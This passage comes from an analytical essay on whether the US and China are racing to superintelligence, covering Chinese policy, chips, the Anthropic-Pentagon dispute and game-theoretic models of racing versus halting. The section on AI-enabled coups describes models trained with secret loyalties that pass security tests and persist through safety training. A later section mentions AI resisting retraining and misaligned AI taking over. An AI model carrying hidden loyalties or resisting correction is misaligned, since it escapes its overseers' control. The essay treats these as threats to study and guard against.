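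Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reviewed Chinese policy for The Wire China in 2025 and concluded that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and considered today's methods a promising step, but probably not enough. China's top leaders hadn't made AGI a national priority, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project.

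The Chinese government mainly wanted AI to help the economy move away from growth based on cheap exports, so it tried to get more computing power and data to companies of all sizes. After Chinese models caught up with Western ones on some measures in 2024, it promoted adoption even harder through a policy called AI Plus. A 2024 resolution on reform, which Xi Jinping helped to draft, led to a law promising private businesses stronger rights. The government would be unlikely to make that promise if it were preparing to take over the country's AI laboratories.

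Adoption can even slow work on AGI, because both need chips. At the January summit, Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that serving customers already took up the vast majority of his team's computing power. He thought American companies could devote far more of theirs to next-generation research.

Liang's remarks to investors suggest that nobody is directing China's AI industry. He said that resources were spread thin across far too many companies building the same kind of model, whereas the United States had about three. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have merged some of the Chinese companies. Liang also said that the Chinese government wouldn't give him "a single cent". ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, because the Communist Party has great power over a small laboratory and Liang wanted investors to believe he would be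 careful with their money.

China has also proposed international cooperation on AI risks. In February 2025, Chinese researchers and policy experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Later that year Premier Li Qiang announced a global action plan that called for safe, controllable AI and common technical standards. At home, the 2024 resolution proposed a system for overseeing AI security. These proposals are weak evidence of restraint because China gives up little by making them, and a country that is behind has an interest in rules that might slow the leader. But we would also expect them from a government that takes the risks seriously. The United States could learn more by negotiating over them than by guessing at China's motives.

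None of this rules out a secret programme, since a government would be unlikely to mention one in a published plan. But a secret programme would be hard to hide, for the same reasons that Hendrycks thinks an American one would be. A more serious limitation is that the review by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke is from 2025, and Chinese companies have become more ambitious since then. Officials in Beijing could also change policy in much less time than it takes to build a data centre.

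### Ordinary competition

China competes in ordinary AI. Egypt Independent reports that Chinese companies lead global downloads of freely available models. By September 2025, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 600 million times and made over 170,000 new models from them. Alibaba also announced data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands.

The two governments compete over the conditions of this trade. On 30 April 2026, two weeks before a summit between Trump and Xi, the US Federal Communications Commission tightened its rules for electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Beijing protested. Before the summit, Zhang (2026) suggested that the most important bargaining might be over chips, models, supply chains and technical standards. These stakes are large, especially given the military uses of AI that the US-China Commission described, but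 countries can compete over them for decades without anyone building a superintelligence.

### Could China catch up?

Chips are China's most obvious weakness. Lin estimated that the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. Liang has publicly lamented the American restrictions. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in a debate on export controls, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

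Money may be more of a problem than he admitted. In 2025 Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan, then about $52 billion, on AI infrastructure over three years. Stargate's backers announced up to $500 billion over four years. On those figures, Stargate would spend about seven times as much per year, although it combines several companies and some of the money may not materialise.

A country's total computing power is a poor guide to how far behind it is in AI. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a Chinese company whose training run is a tenth as large as its American rival's would need about two years to match the American model. With a run a hundredth as large, it would need over four years. Yet Amodei estimated that DeepSeek was only 7 to 10 months behind in January 2025. Chinese companies may use their chips more efficiently, concentrate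 them on fewer experiments or learn from American models.

Computing power would matter more in an intelligence explosion than it does now. A company can copy a published method, but automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. With ten times as many chips, an American company could run perhaps ten times as many automated researchers. China could therefore stay within a year of the United States while people do the research, then fall far behind once AI does it.

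Chinese developers expect to stay behind for some time. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang said the gap might even be widening. He thought open releases led people to overestimate China's progress, because the best American models are mostly closed.

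Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, was more hopeful. He believed that Chinese teams could usually reproduce something within months of others proving it possible, and that China had plenty of electricity. But he thought it lacked advanced chipmaking machines, mature software for its own chips and enough people willing to try unproven ideas. If he is right, China is well placed to follow the United States closely but less likely to overtake it, and its progress would depend partly on American companies continuing to show what works.

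Liang thought the main gap was in expertly labelled training data. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers are working on this, and he expected Chinese companies to handle the problem fairly well within a year. He had a reason to sound optimistic in front of investors, just as developers who want more chips have a reason to emphasise the shortage.

The shortage may ease. Alibaba's new Zhenwu V900 chip is three times as fast as its predecessor, according to Wu, and customers will be able to link up to 500,000 of them. Commercial production should begin in early 2027. The company plans models two to four times the size of its current flagship, but Wu admitted that demand still far exceeded supply.

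### Who promoted the idea of a race

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, studies how the American technology industry promoted the idea of a race with China. Transformer published an account of this history by one of the four. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal in 2018, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI later cited China in asking for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

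Under President Biden, fear of China became a reason to restrict trade. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called in 2021 for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the administration imposed broad controls on chips and equipment in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared, some officials began to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Under Trump, companies have used the rivalry with China to argue for less regulation. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, calling this an open secret in Washington.

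Alexandr Wang went furthest when, in January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". *Superintelligence Strategy*, published about six weeks later with Wang and Schmidt as co-authors, warns that an attempt to win outright would provoke sabotage. The two positions are compatible if winning means having better chips and wider adoption, but few readers of the advertisement would have understood it that way.

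Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage and compare the story to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

The lobbying record is a good reason to distrust these companies' warnings about China, especially since they have used them to justify opposite policies. But it isn't evidence about whether China is racing, because a company can profit from a true warning. Transformer's article accepts that some people who believe in the race have legitimate concerns.

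### The case that the race is real

Wu and Yang are prominent Chinese executives, and their public speeches promoting AGI or superintelligence make Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" harder to defend. They don't speak for the government, but the Party would probably have discouraged them if it strongly disapproved. Edelman, a guest on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), thought Americans relied too much on the idea of a race. But he also said some people on both sides truly believed in one, and that it was "more baked into the dynamic in China", whereas Americans more often used it to advance other aims.

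A secret Chinese programme is harder to rule out. Rendall and colleagues point out that China doesn't surround AI with anything like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies have given away many of their best models, which would be an odd choice if they were seeking a decisive advantage. But a government can order companies to stop publishing. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, also suggests that advances might take forms that people don't recognise as intelligence, so analysts who count chips and test chatbots could miss them. However, CSET doesn't treat AGI as an especially probable result of this research, and the possibility of undetectable progress is a weak reason to start a crash programme.

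There is better evidence that Chinese companies get technology illicitly. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", which fits Scher and colleagues' estimate of large-scale smuggling, and Amodei wants American models better protected against copying. This suggests that Chinese companies badly want frontier AI and that some will break American rules to get it. But smuggling and copying are just as useful to a company that only wants to stay close behind at low cost, and a country that can count on copying the leader's results has less reason to risk going first.

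### How preparing for a race can start one

If China isn't racing, an American attempt to win could persuade it to start. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the idea that a race is under way becomes widely accepted. This could happen even if both sides act in good faith, because each has to judge the other's intentions from actions that also have innocent explanations.

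Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials see a 20% chance that the United States is seeking total dominance through AI. They would expect strict chip controls with 90% probability if it were, but with only 30% probability if it merely wanted to slow down China's military. Once the controls appear, their estimate should rise:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

A second, equally suspicious step, such as an official call for an AGI Manhattan Project, would raise the probability to 69%. Chinese officials could reach this estimate without being paranoid or reasoning badly. If they respond by buying more chips and protecting their laboratories, American officials can make the same calculation about China and will see more reason for their original fear.

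*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a "snowball effect" already under way, in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that America's aggressive approach risks conflict and undermines efforts to agree on AI safety.

The clearest effect so far has been on chips. Chinese companies are hurrying to replace Nvidia's products as American controls tighten, and Liang told investors that DeepSeek buys Huawei's chips mainly to support a domestic industry. Having its own chips would make China harder to restrain through export controls or a treaty that relies on tracking a few suppliers. But China already wanted to depend less on foreign technology before the 2022 controls, so the United States probably accelerated this effort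 rather than caused it. Making chips isn't the same as racing to superintelligence, though it would make a later race easier.

The argument applies better to the government than to the companies. Liang has his own reasons for wanting AGI and would probably pursue it whatever Washington did. Chinese officials seem less convinced about AGI, so American actions could more easily frighten them into a race. They may also become convinced without any American provocation, by watching what the models can do.

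Fear of a race can also limit Washington's choices. Once officials describe leadership in AI as a matter of national survival, slowing down looks like surrender, even if China isn't racing. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner and Amodei, whose plans both depend on giving up part of a lead.

### Does the United States act as if it were racing?

American policy has been less consistent than the rhetoric. The Trump administration titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*, but in 2025 it decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) describes how this decision angered national-security experts in Washington. The administration later allowed conditional sales of the more powerful H200.

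Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that the government hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture. That seems right if the race is to superintelligence. Someone who believed, like Amodei, that China could reach powerful AI only with millions of advanced chips would be very reluctant to sell it any. But the sales make more sense if the administration is competing for customers, since Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke noted in 2025 that the administration seemed more sceptical of AGI than Biden's had been, and cared more about keeping the world dependent on American technology.

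A Chinese official could find the sales reassuring, since a country seeking total dominance would be unlikely to approve them. In the calculation above, the sales would lower the estimate again. The effect would be small if the United States kept changing its rules, because the official would wonder how long the sales would last.

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, alongside the new hotline for incidents. This is also hard to reconcile with the claim that cooperation is hopeless, but it doesn't prove that either side has stopped competing, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated throughout their arms race. A hotline could still be useful if an AI system caused damage that looked like an attack, as OpenAI's agents might have done had they hacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face. The dialogue would matter more if it led to inspections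 or limits on training, since those would restrict what each country could build.

### What the evidence supports

Liang's investment and the statements from Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot leave little doubt that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and at least two of these companies are using AI to improve their own models. It is less clear that they feel any urgency to build it before the Americans.

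There is little public evidence that the Chinese government directs or funds a race to superintelligence. Its known policies mostly concern adopting AI, and the industry is too fragmented to look like a national project. A state-led race is therefore unlikely for now, but this conclusion warrants only moderate confidence because the most detailed evidence is from 2025 and officials may be hiding some of their plans.

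China is competing hard in ordinary AI, but that doesn't prove its government is seeking superintelligence.

The claim that China could catch up is the most uncertain of the four. China can probably stay close behind as long as people do most of the research and American methods are easy to copy. It looks unlikely to overtake the United States within a few years because it is short of chips, and overtaking would be even harder if AI research were automated first. Better Chinese chips, larger American chip exports or a successful theft could change that.

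If the Chinese government decided to race to superintelligence, there would probably be some visible signs. It might name AGI as a national target, merge the leading laboratories, or reserve Huawei's best chips for one of them. At present, Huawei reportedly allocates DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest chips, fewer than it sells to the big internet companies.

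## Who would control the winning system?

If the United States built superintelligence before China did, a small number of Americans would decide what to do with it. The case for racing assumes that they would use it better than the Chinese Communist Party. Whether they would depends partly on who they were, and more on whether anyone else could stop them. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage could turn today's international anarchy into a hierarchy with itself at the top. The people who controlled the system could gain similar power over everyone else in that state.

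### Who would give the orders

Aschenbrenner, in *The Project*, argues that private companies can't develop superintelligence safely because their security is poor and competition pushes them to neglect safety. He wants "a sane chain of command", which means the American government's. He trusts the constitution to restrain whoever is at the top of that chain. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him as saying that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years".

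They have, but every president in that time has needed many people to carry out his orders, so the record provides little evidence about a president who doesn't.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also argues for a national programme, pays more attention to the danger. It proposes mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. This is an odd model, because the chain of command is good at stopping a rogue officer from firing a missile but gives nobody a veto over the president.

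Amodei's entente involves several governments and companies, so nobody would automatically command everything. He wrote in January 2026 that democracies need limits on using AI against their own people. But he has said more about what the coalition should do with its military superiority than about who would decide if its members disagreed. If most of the best models and chips were American, the other members might have little influence.

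Hendrycks and his co-authors propose MAIM to prevent any country from winning. This would protect China and the United States from a monopoly held by the other. It would do much less to protect either population from its own leaders, since governments could keep adopting AI below the red line. Seizing control of one country may also take far less advanced AI than dominating every nuclear power.

### The people a leader needs

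On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got inside to vote the declaration down within hours, partly because crowds got in the troops' way and partly because many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Any leader who tries to seize power illegally needs other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to surround the parliament, officials have to keep paying salaries, and telephone companies have to cut off the opposition. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn a journalist, and a leader who expects this may never try.

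An obedient AI could do these people's jobs. Some of the work, such as guarding a building, would require robots, like the robot army and police force Aschenbrenner imagines serving a dictator. But monitoring messages, running a ministry and breaking into an opponent's computers require only software.

The number of people a coup needs also affects its chance of success. In an invented example, if a plot needs 20 commanders and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all respond in the same way, so if the model had a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 copies obeyed would be nearly 90%. The same uniformity could prevent a coup if the developers had reliably trained the model to refuse.

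Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied this danger for the research group Forethought. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025) they argue that one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They describe these routes:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or general replaces human staff with AI systems that obey him personally. Nobody has to hide anything, and each replacement may look like an ordinary way to save money.
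- **Secret loyalty.** People who run an AI project train its models to serve them covertly. The models pass security tests, the armed forces adopt them, and they act on their hidden instructions later.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives have AI that nobody else can use, with superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion and weapons design. They use it to gain power gradually until they can take the rest.

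Secret loyalty is especially worrying if AI systems design their successors, because it could pass from one generation to the next. Safety training might not remove it, just as it fails to remove some planted faults.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI projects to make and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They argue that governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely and buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. In the example above, if the plot needed help from three independently built models, each with a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all three would help would fall to 73%. That is a modest improvement, so having several suppliers helps much more if each has also trained its model to refuse.

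The Project would make some of these safeguards harder to adopt. Merging the laboratories would leave the government with one supplier, and extreme secrecy would keep most outsiders away from the best models. Both might help keep the technology from China, but they would also give a few people exclusive access.

### Would winning protect democracy?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American project to build superintelligence would endanger the democracy it was supposed to defend. If superintelligence would defeat any foreign army, as advocates of racing assume, the people who controlled it would have a similar advantage over everyone else in the United States, which would make a successful coup far more likely. Democracy would survive only if those people were both competent and well-meaning.

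A military advantage abroad becomes an advantage at home only if the technology can also replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. In 1945 the United States had a weapon that no other country could match, but President Truman couldn't have used the atomic bomb to run the Treasury, arrest senators or govern without Congress. Superintelligence probably could replace the people a ruler needs, so the argument still holds, but it depends on this replacement at least as much as on military power.

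Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be compatible with democracy only if it followed moral or constitutional principles that took priority over its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Choosing those principles would involve law and political philosophy as well as engineering, and the public would need a say. A project racing in secret would have little time for this.

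They go further and suggest that effective limits on superintelligence may be impossible, in which case the best available outcome would be an enlightened despot. That seems too pessimistic to assume from the start. A legislature could, for example, require several institutions to approve any change to the system's instructions. Such a rule might not hold, but it would be much easier to establish before anyone had the system than afterwards. A race makes early adoption less likely because officials have strong reason to postpone constitutional questions until they have won.

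### Would private control be worse?

Aschenbrenner replies that someone will control superintelligence, and that a chief executive would be worse than a president. Voters can remove a president, courts can overrule him and Congress can refuse him money. A chief executive answers mainly to a board and shareholders.

A board's formal power can matter less than the employees' cooperation. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he was back within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. If a company's research were mostly automated, its employees would have much less power too.

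The other half of the reply is that companies are easier to steal from than governments. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that within 12 to 24 months American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party. A government could protect a project better than most companies do. But it could also require companies to improve their security without taking them over, and government projects also leak, as the Manhattan Project did.

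The comparison also leaves out the power each side already has. The government has an army, police forces and prisons. An AI company has none of these, so it would need to defeat the state or win it over before it could rule anyone. Putting the best AI under the president's command would combine the AI's power with the state's.

The reply therefore works as an argument against leaving companies unsupervised, but it doesn't show that a single government project would be safer than several regulated companies. Spies would have more targets with several companies, and competition may make the companies less careful about alignment. But different people would still control the most capable AI and the army, and each group could refuse the other's demands.

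### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Such a refusal led to a long legal dispute in 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had started using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, it demanded access to them for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

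In February 2026 Anthropic rejected a demand from the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to remove the remaining limits, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* ("The Conflict Between the Pentagon and the Company That Develops Claude"). On 4 March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation prevents defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

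Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that in August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one of them was retaliation for the company's public criticism and not a response to a credible threat. She found that it violated the First Amendment and permanently blocked it.

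On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The law covers suppliers who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority read "manipulate" broadly, to include arranging or controlling it. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that the model would fail to do something the department considered necessary and authorised.

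The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once the department was using it. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

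On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court or the department changes it, the surviving designation bars Claude from defence work, but not from work for the rest of the federal government.

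The department has a reasonable argument. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which much of his supply chain works on. Those limits are wider than the two in Anthropic's petition, and he may have meant the company's standard terms. But even two limits could matter in a war, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the United States fights. Another company might choose much worse limits or keep them secret.

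On the other hand, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are two of the things a leader would most want in order to rule without people's cooperation. Anthropic acted a little like the officer who won't send his troops into parliament. Its refusal cost it the department's business and, by its own estimate, billions of dollars, but it didn't restrict what the department could do with other companies' AI. A supplier's refusal is a strong check only while the customer can't replace the supplier. The department depended on Claude for a time. It used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

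The courts provide some support for Aschenbrenner's faith in checks and balances, since the government had to obey when Judge Lin ruled against it. But the government needed only one win to keep Claude out of defence work, and it got one. The litigation also took nearly seven months from the designation to the appeals court's ruling, more than half the time Aschenbrenner expects between AGI and vastly superhuman AI.

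The ruling might also discourage one of the safeguards that Davidson and his co-authors recommend, which is for developers to build models that refuse to help with a coup. Such a refusal is a restriction, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The department asked only for lawful uses, and a coup is unlawful, so a developer might be able to defend a narrow refusal. But someone has to judge whether an order is lawful, and leaders who seize power usually claim to be acting within the law, as President Yoon did.

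Congress could settle much of this by deciding which military uses of AI are lawful. Its limits would bind both the department and every supplier, and voters could change them. "All lawful uses" would then be a much safer standard. At present, the limits depend on a contract negotiation between an executive branch that wants fewer of them and a company that could lose the government as a customer.

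### What each proposal specifies

The table includes the MIRI treaty for comparison.

| Proposal | Who gives the orders | Safeguards against abuse of power | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Project | The US government, through one chain of command | Existing constitutional checks | How those checks would restrain a leader who could replace the people behind them |
| The entente | Democratic governments, and the companies that own the models | Competing companies, outside evaluators and limits on using AI against a country's own citizens | How members would settle disagreements, and who would stop a government that ignored the limits |
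| MAIM | Each state's own leaders | The threat of sabotage against a bid for global dominance | How citizens would be safe from AI below the red line, and who would supervise a later joint project |
| The MIRI treaty | Nobody, because members may not build superintelligence | American and Chinese vetoes, with inspections | How governments may use the models that already exist |

All three alternatives to a halt focus more on rival states than on a country's own leaders. This is understandable in proposals about national security, but it is a serious omission in the case for racing, which is meant to produce a freer world if the right country wins.

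### Why obedience isn't enough

A superintelligence perfectly aligned with its user's intentions would help the user overthrow the government if the user intended to. Solving alignment in this sense would remove the danger of an AI that nobody can correct, but it would leave an extremely capable AI that obeys its user and has no moral values of its own.

Developers could instead train the AI to refuse certain orders. However, if it also resisted retraining, people would lose some control over it, and any mistake in its principles might become permanent. If it accepted retraining, a leader who controlled the training could remove the refusals. The second design seems safer, but it works only if no single person can order the retraining, so people outside the leader's control must be able to block it.

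A person who used AI to seize power might not keep it for long. A commenter on the forum post about Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's study argued that such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take over. The plotters would have to trust the AI with weapons and institutions, and couldn't easily have other people supervise it, because those people might oppose the coup.

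## Which premises lead to which response

Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Yudkowsky give similar warnings but recommend opposing responses. The table compares the beliefs that lead them to those responses, along with Amodei's beliefs in September 2026 and those of two groups of researchers who oppose racing.

| | Timeline | Rival's conduct | Risk of losing control | Worth of a lead | Can states verify restraint? | Prescription |
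|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AGI by about 2027, vastly superhuman AI about a year later | Assume an all-out Chinese effort | Real, but probably solvable | Decisive, and it buys time for safety | No, breaking out is too easy | Race, through a government project |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No date, but a recursion could be fast | China would sabotage an American bid | High in a full-speed recursion | Possibly decisive, so rivals won't allow it | Not at first, though inspections could follow | Deter |
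| Yudkowsky and Soares, with MIRI's treaty | No date | Leaders who understand the danger would stop | Close to certain with present methods | Nothing, because the winner dies too | Largely, by tracking chips | Halt everywhere |
| Amodei | A few years at most | China continues unless an agreement binds it | Serious, but manageable with care | Large, and partly spendable on safety | Partly | Slow down and keep the lead |
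| Katzke and Futerman | No position | China would rather stop if the United States did | High if AI brings a sudden, decisive advantage | Self-defeating to pursue | Well enough | Agree not to build it |
| Rendall and colleagues | Possibly within a decade | China isn't racing yet, but might if provoked | Uncertain, but grave | Doubtful, since either side might win | AI is hard to count, though AGI might help monitor agreements | Improve safety and avoid provoking a race |

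Aschenbrenner disagrees with Hendrycks mainly about China and with Yudkowsky mainly about the risk of losing control of AI. For someone who considers that risk moderate, the choice of response depends largely on whether the rival would stop too.

### When racing beats halting

A simple model makes this trade-off explicit. All its numbers are invented. A country values its own victory at 1 and a loss of control at 0, and the other quantities are:

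- q, the chance of losing control if anyone builds superintelligence
- w, the country's chance of winning if it races
- v, the value to the country of a rival's victory
- s, the value of a halt that lasts
- r, the chance that the rival builds superintelligence anyway if the country halts

If the country races, someone builds superintelligence and keeps control of it with probability 1 − q. The winner may be the country or its rival, so:

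value of racing = (1 − q)(w + (1 − w)v)

If the country halts, either the rival builds anyway or the halt lasts:

value of halting = r(1 − q)v + (1 − r)s

Suppose w is 0.8, v is 0.2 and s is 0.8.

| Chance the rival builds anyway (r) | Chance of losing control (q) | Racing | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.756 | 0.242 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.168 | 0.116 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.168 | 0.724 |

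A high r represents a unilateral halt. Racing is then better even if people would lose control four times out of five, because the rival will almost certainly take the same risk and stopping would therefore avoid little of the danger.

A halt with good inspections has a low r, the chance that the rival builds anyway. In that case, the two choices nearly tie when q, the chance of losing control, is 10%, and halting is far better when q is 80%. With these values, halting is better once q exceeds about 88% if r is 90%, 46% if r is 50%, and 12% if r is 10%. So a country should halt roughly when losing control is more likely than the rival's building anyway.

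This also gives a rough idea of how good verification has to be. If q were 30%, inspections and penalties would only need to reduce r, the chance that the treaty fails, to about 32% for the treaty to be as good as a race.

The value of a lasting halt also matters. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases might value a lasting halt at only 0.5. Even with r at 0.1, racing would then be better unless q exceeded 45%. This seems a better argument for racing than the claim that treaties never work, because it applies even to a treaty that works.

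### What the model leaves out

The model does not include the risk of war. In the case where racing and halting are nearly tied, a 3% chance that racing would cause a war as bad as losing control is enough to make halting better.

It also assumes that q is the same however people build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner would object that a leader can spend part of its lead on safety. Suppose q is 30% and r is 0.1, so that halting wins 0.734 to 0.588. If the country could use its lead to cut its own risk to 10%, racing would be worth 0.748 and narrowly win.

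Competition could have the opposite effect. If r is 0.5 and q would be 10% without a race, halting is worth 0.49, and racing becomes worse than halting if the rush pushes the risk above about 42%. If r is 0.9, the threshold is 71%. The danger of cutting corners is therefore a much better argument for a treaty that has some chance of working than for stopping alone.

Two other omissions make halting look worse than it is. A country that catches its rival cheating can start building again, but in the model it has to wait and watch. The model also counts the country's victory as a complete success, even if a few people use the winning system to take over the country.

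### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they stayed silent than if they betrayed each other. If AI is like this, each country will race even though both would prefer that neither did.

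A trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, is easier to escape. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The two sides still need a way to reassure each other, but neither gives up an advantage by keeping an agreement.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when each description fits. In their model, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development, and exactly one gets AGI first. The first country gets a benefit A and the second gets a smaller benefit B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risk. A careful country facing an accelerating rival has a chance x, below 50%, of getting AGI first.

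A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, and in a trust dilemma if it is less.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80, or 24, before subtracting the cost.

| | Cost of 10 | Cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 each | 60 each |
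| One accelerates | 74 for the fast country, 26 for the careful one | 44 for the fast country, −4 for the careful one |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

At a cost of 10, a country should accelerate whatever its rival does. At a cost of 40, it should be careful if its rival is careful, since 60 is better than 44, but it should still accelerate if its rival accelerates, since 20 is better than −4.

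This last result depends on the assumption that the cost is the same for one racer as for two, which Abraham and colleagues suggest changing in later work. If a second racer doubled the cost from 40 to 80, joining the race would be worth −20, and a country would do better to stay careful even if its rival accelerated.

They also assume that both governments judge the risks the same way. This is a big assumption, because a government that considered c negligible would still accelerate, however worried its rival was. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, considers risks that build up over time and also finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

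### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual premises for racing imply that the race is a trust dilemma. The main premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They reply that this would require a very sudden leap in ability, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one or attack before it was complete. But a sudden leap would leave little time to develop methods of control, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system able to defeat every army.

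They make a similar argument about war. The United States could avoid provoking an attack if China didn't understand what superintelligence would do, but then China wouldn't be racing to build it. The United States could try to hide its project, but they think this is unlikely to work. Or China might hold off because it expected to win the race, but then the American lead would be too small to leave any time for safety.

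This argument is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who wants both a sudden, decisive advantage and a comfortable lead. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to improve gradually and wants the United States to stay ahead for economic reasons. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both build, and 2 for the builder and 0 for the other if only one builds. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but this doesn't fit their explanation.) Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better if p is above about 11%.

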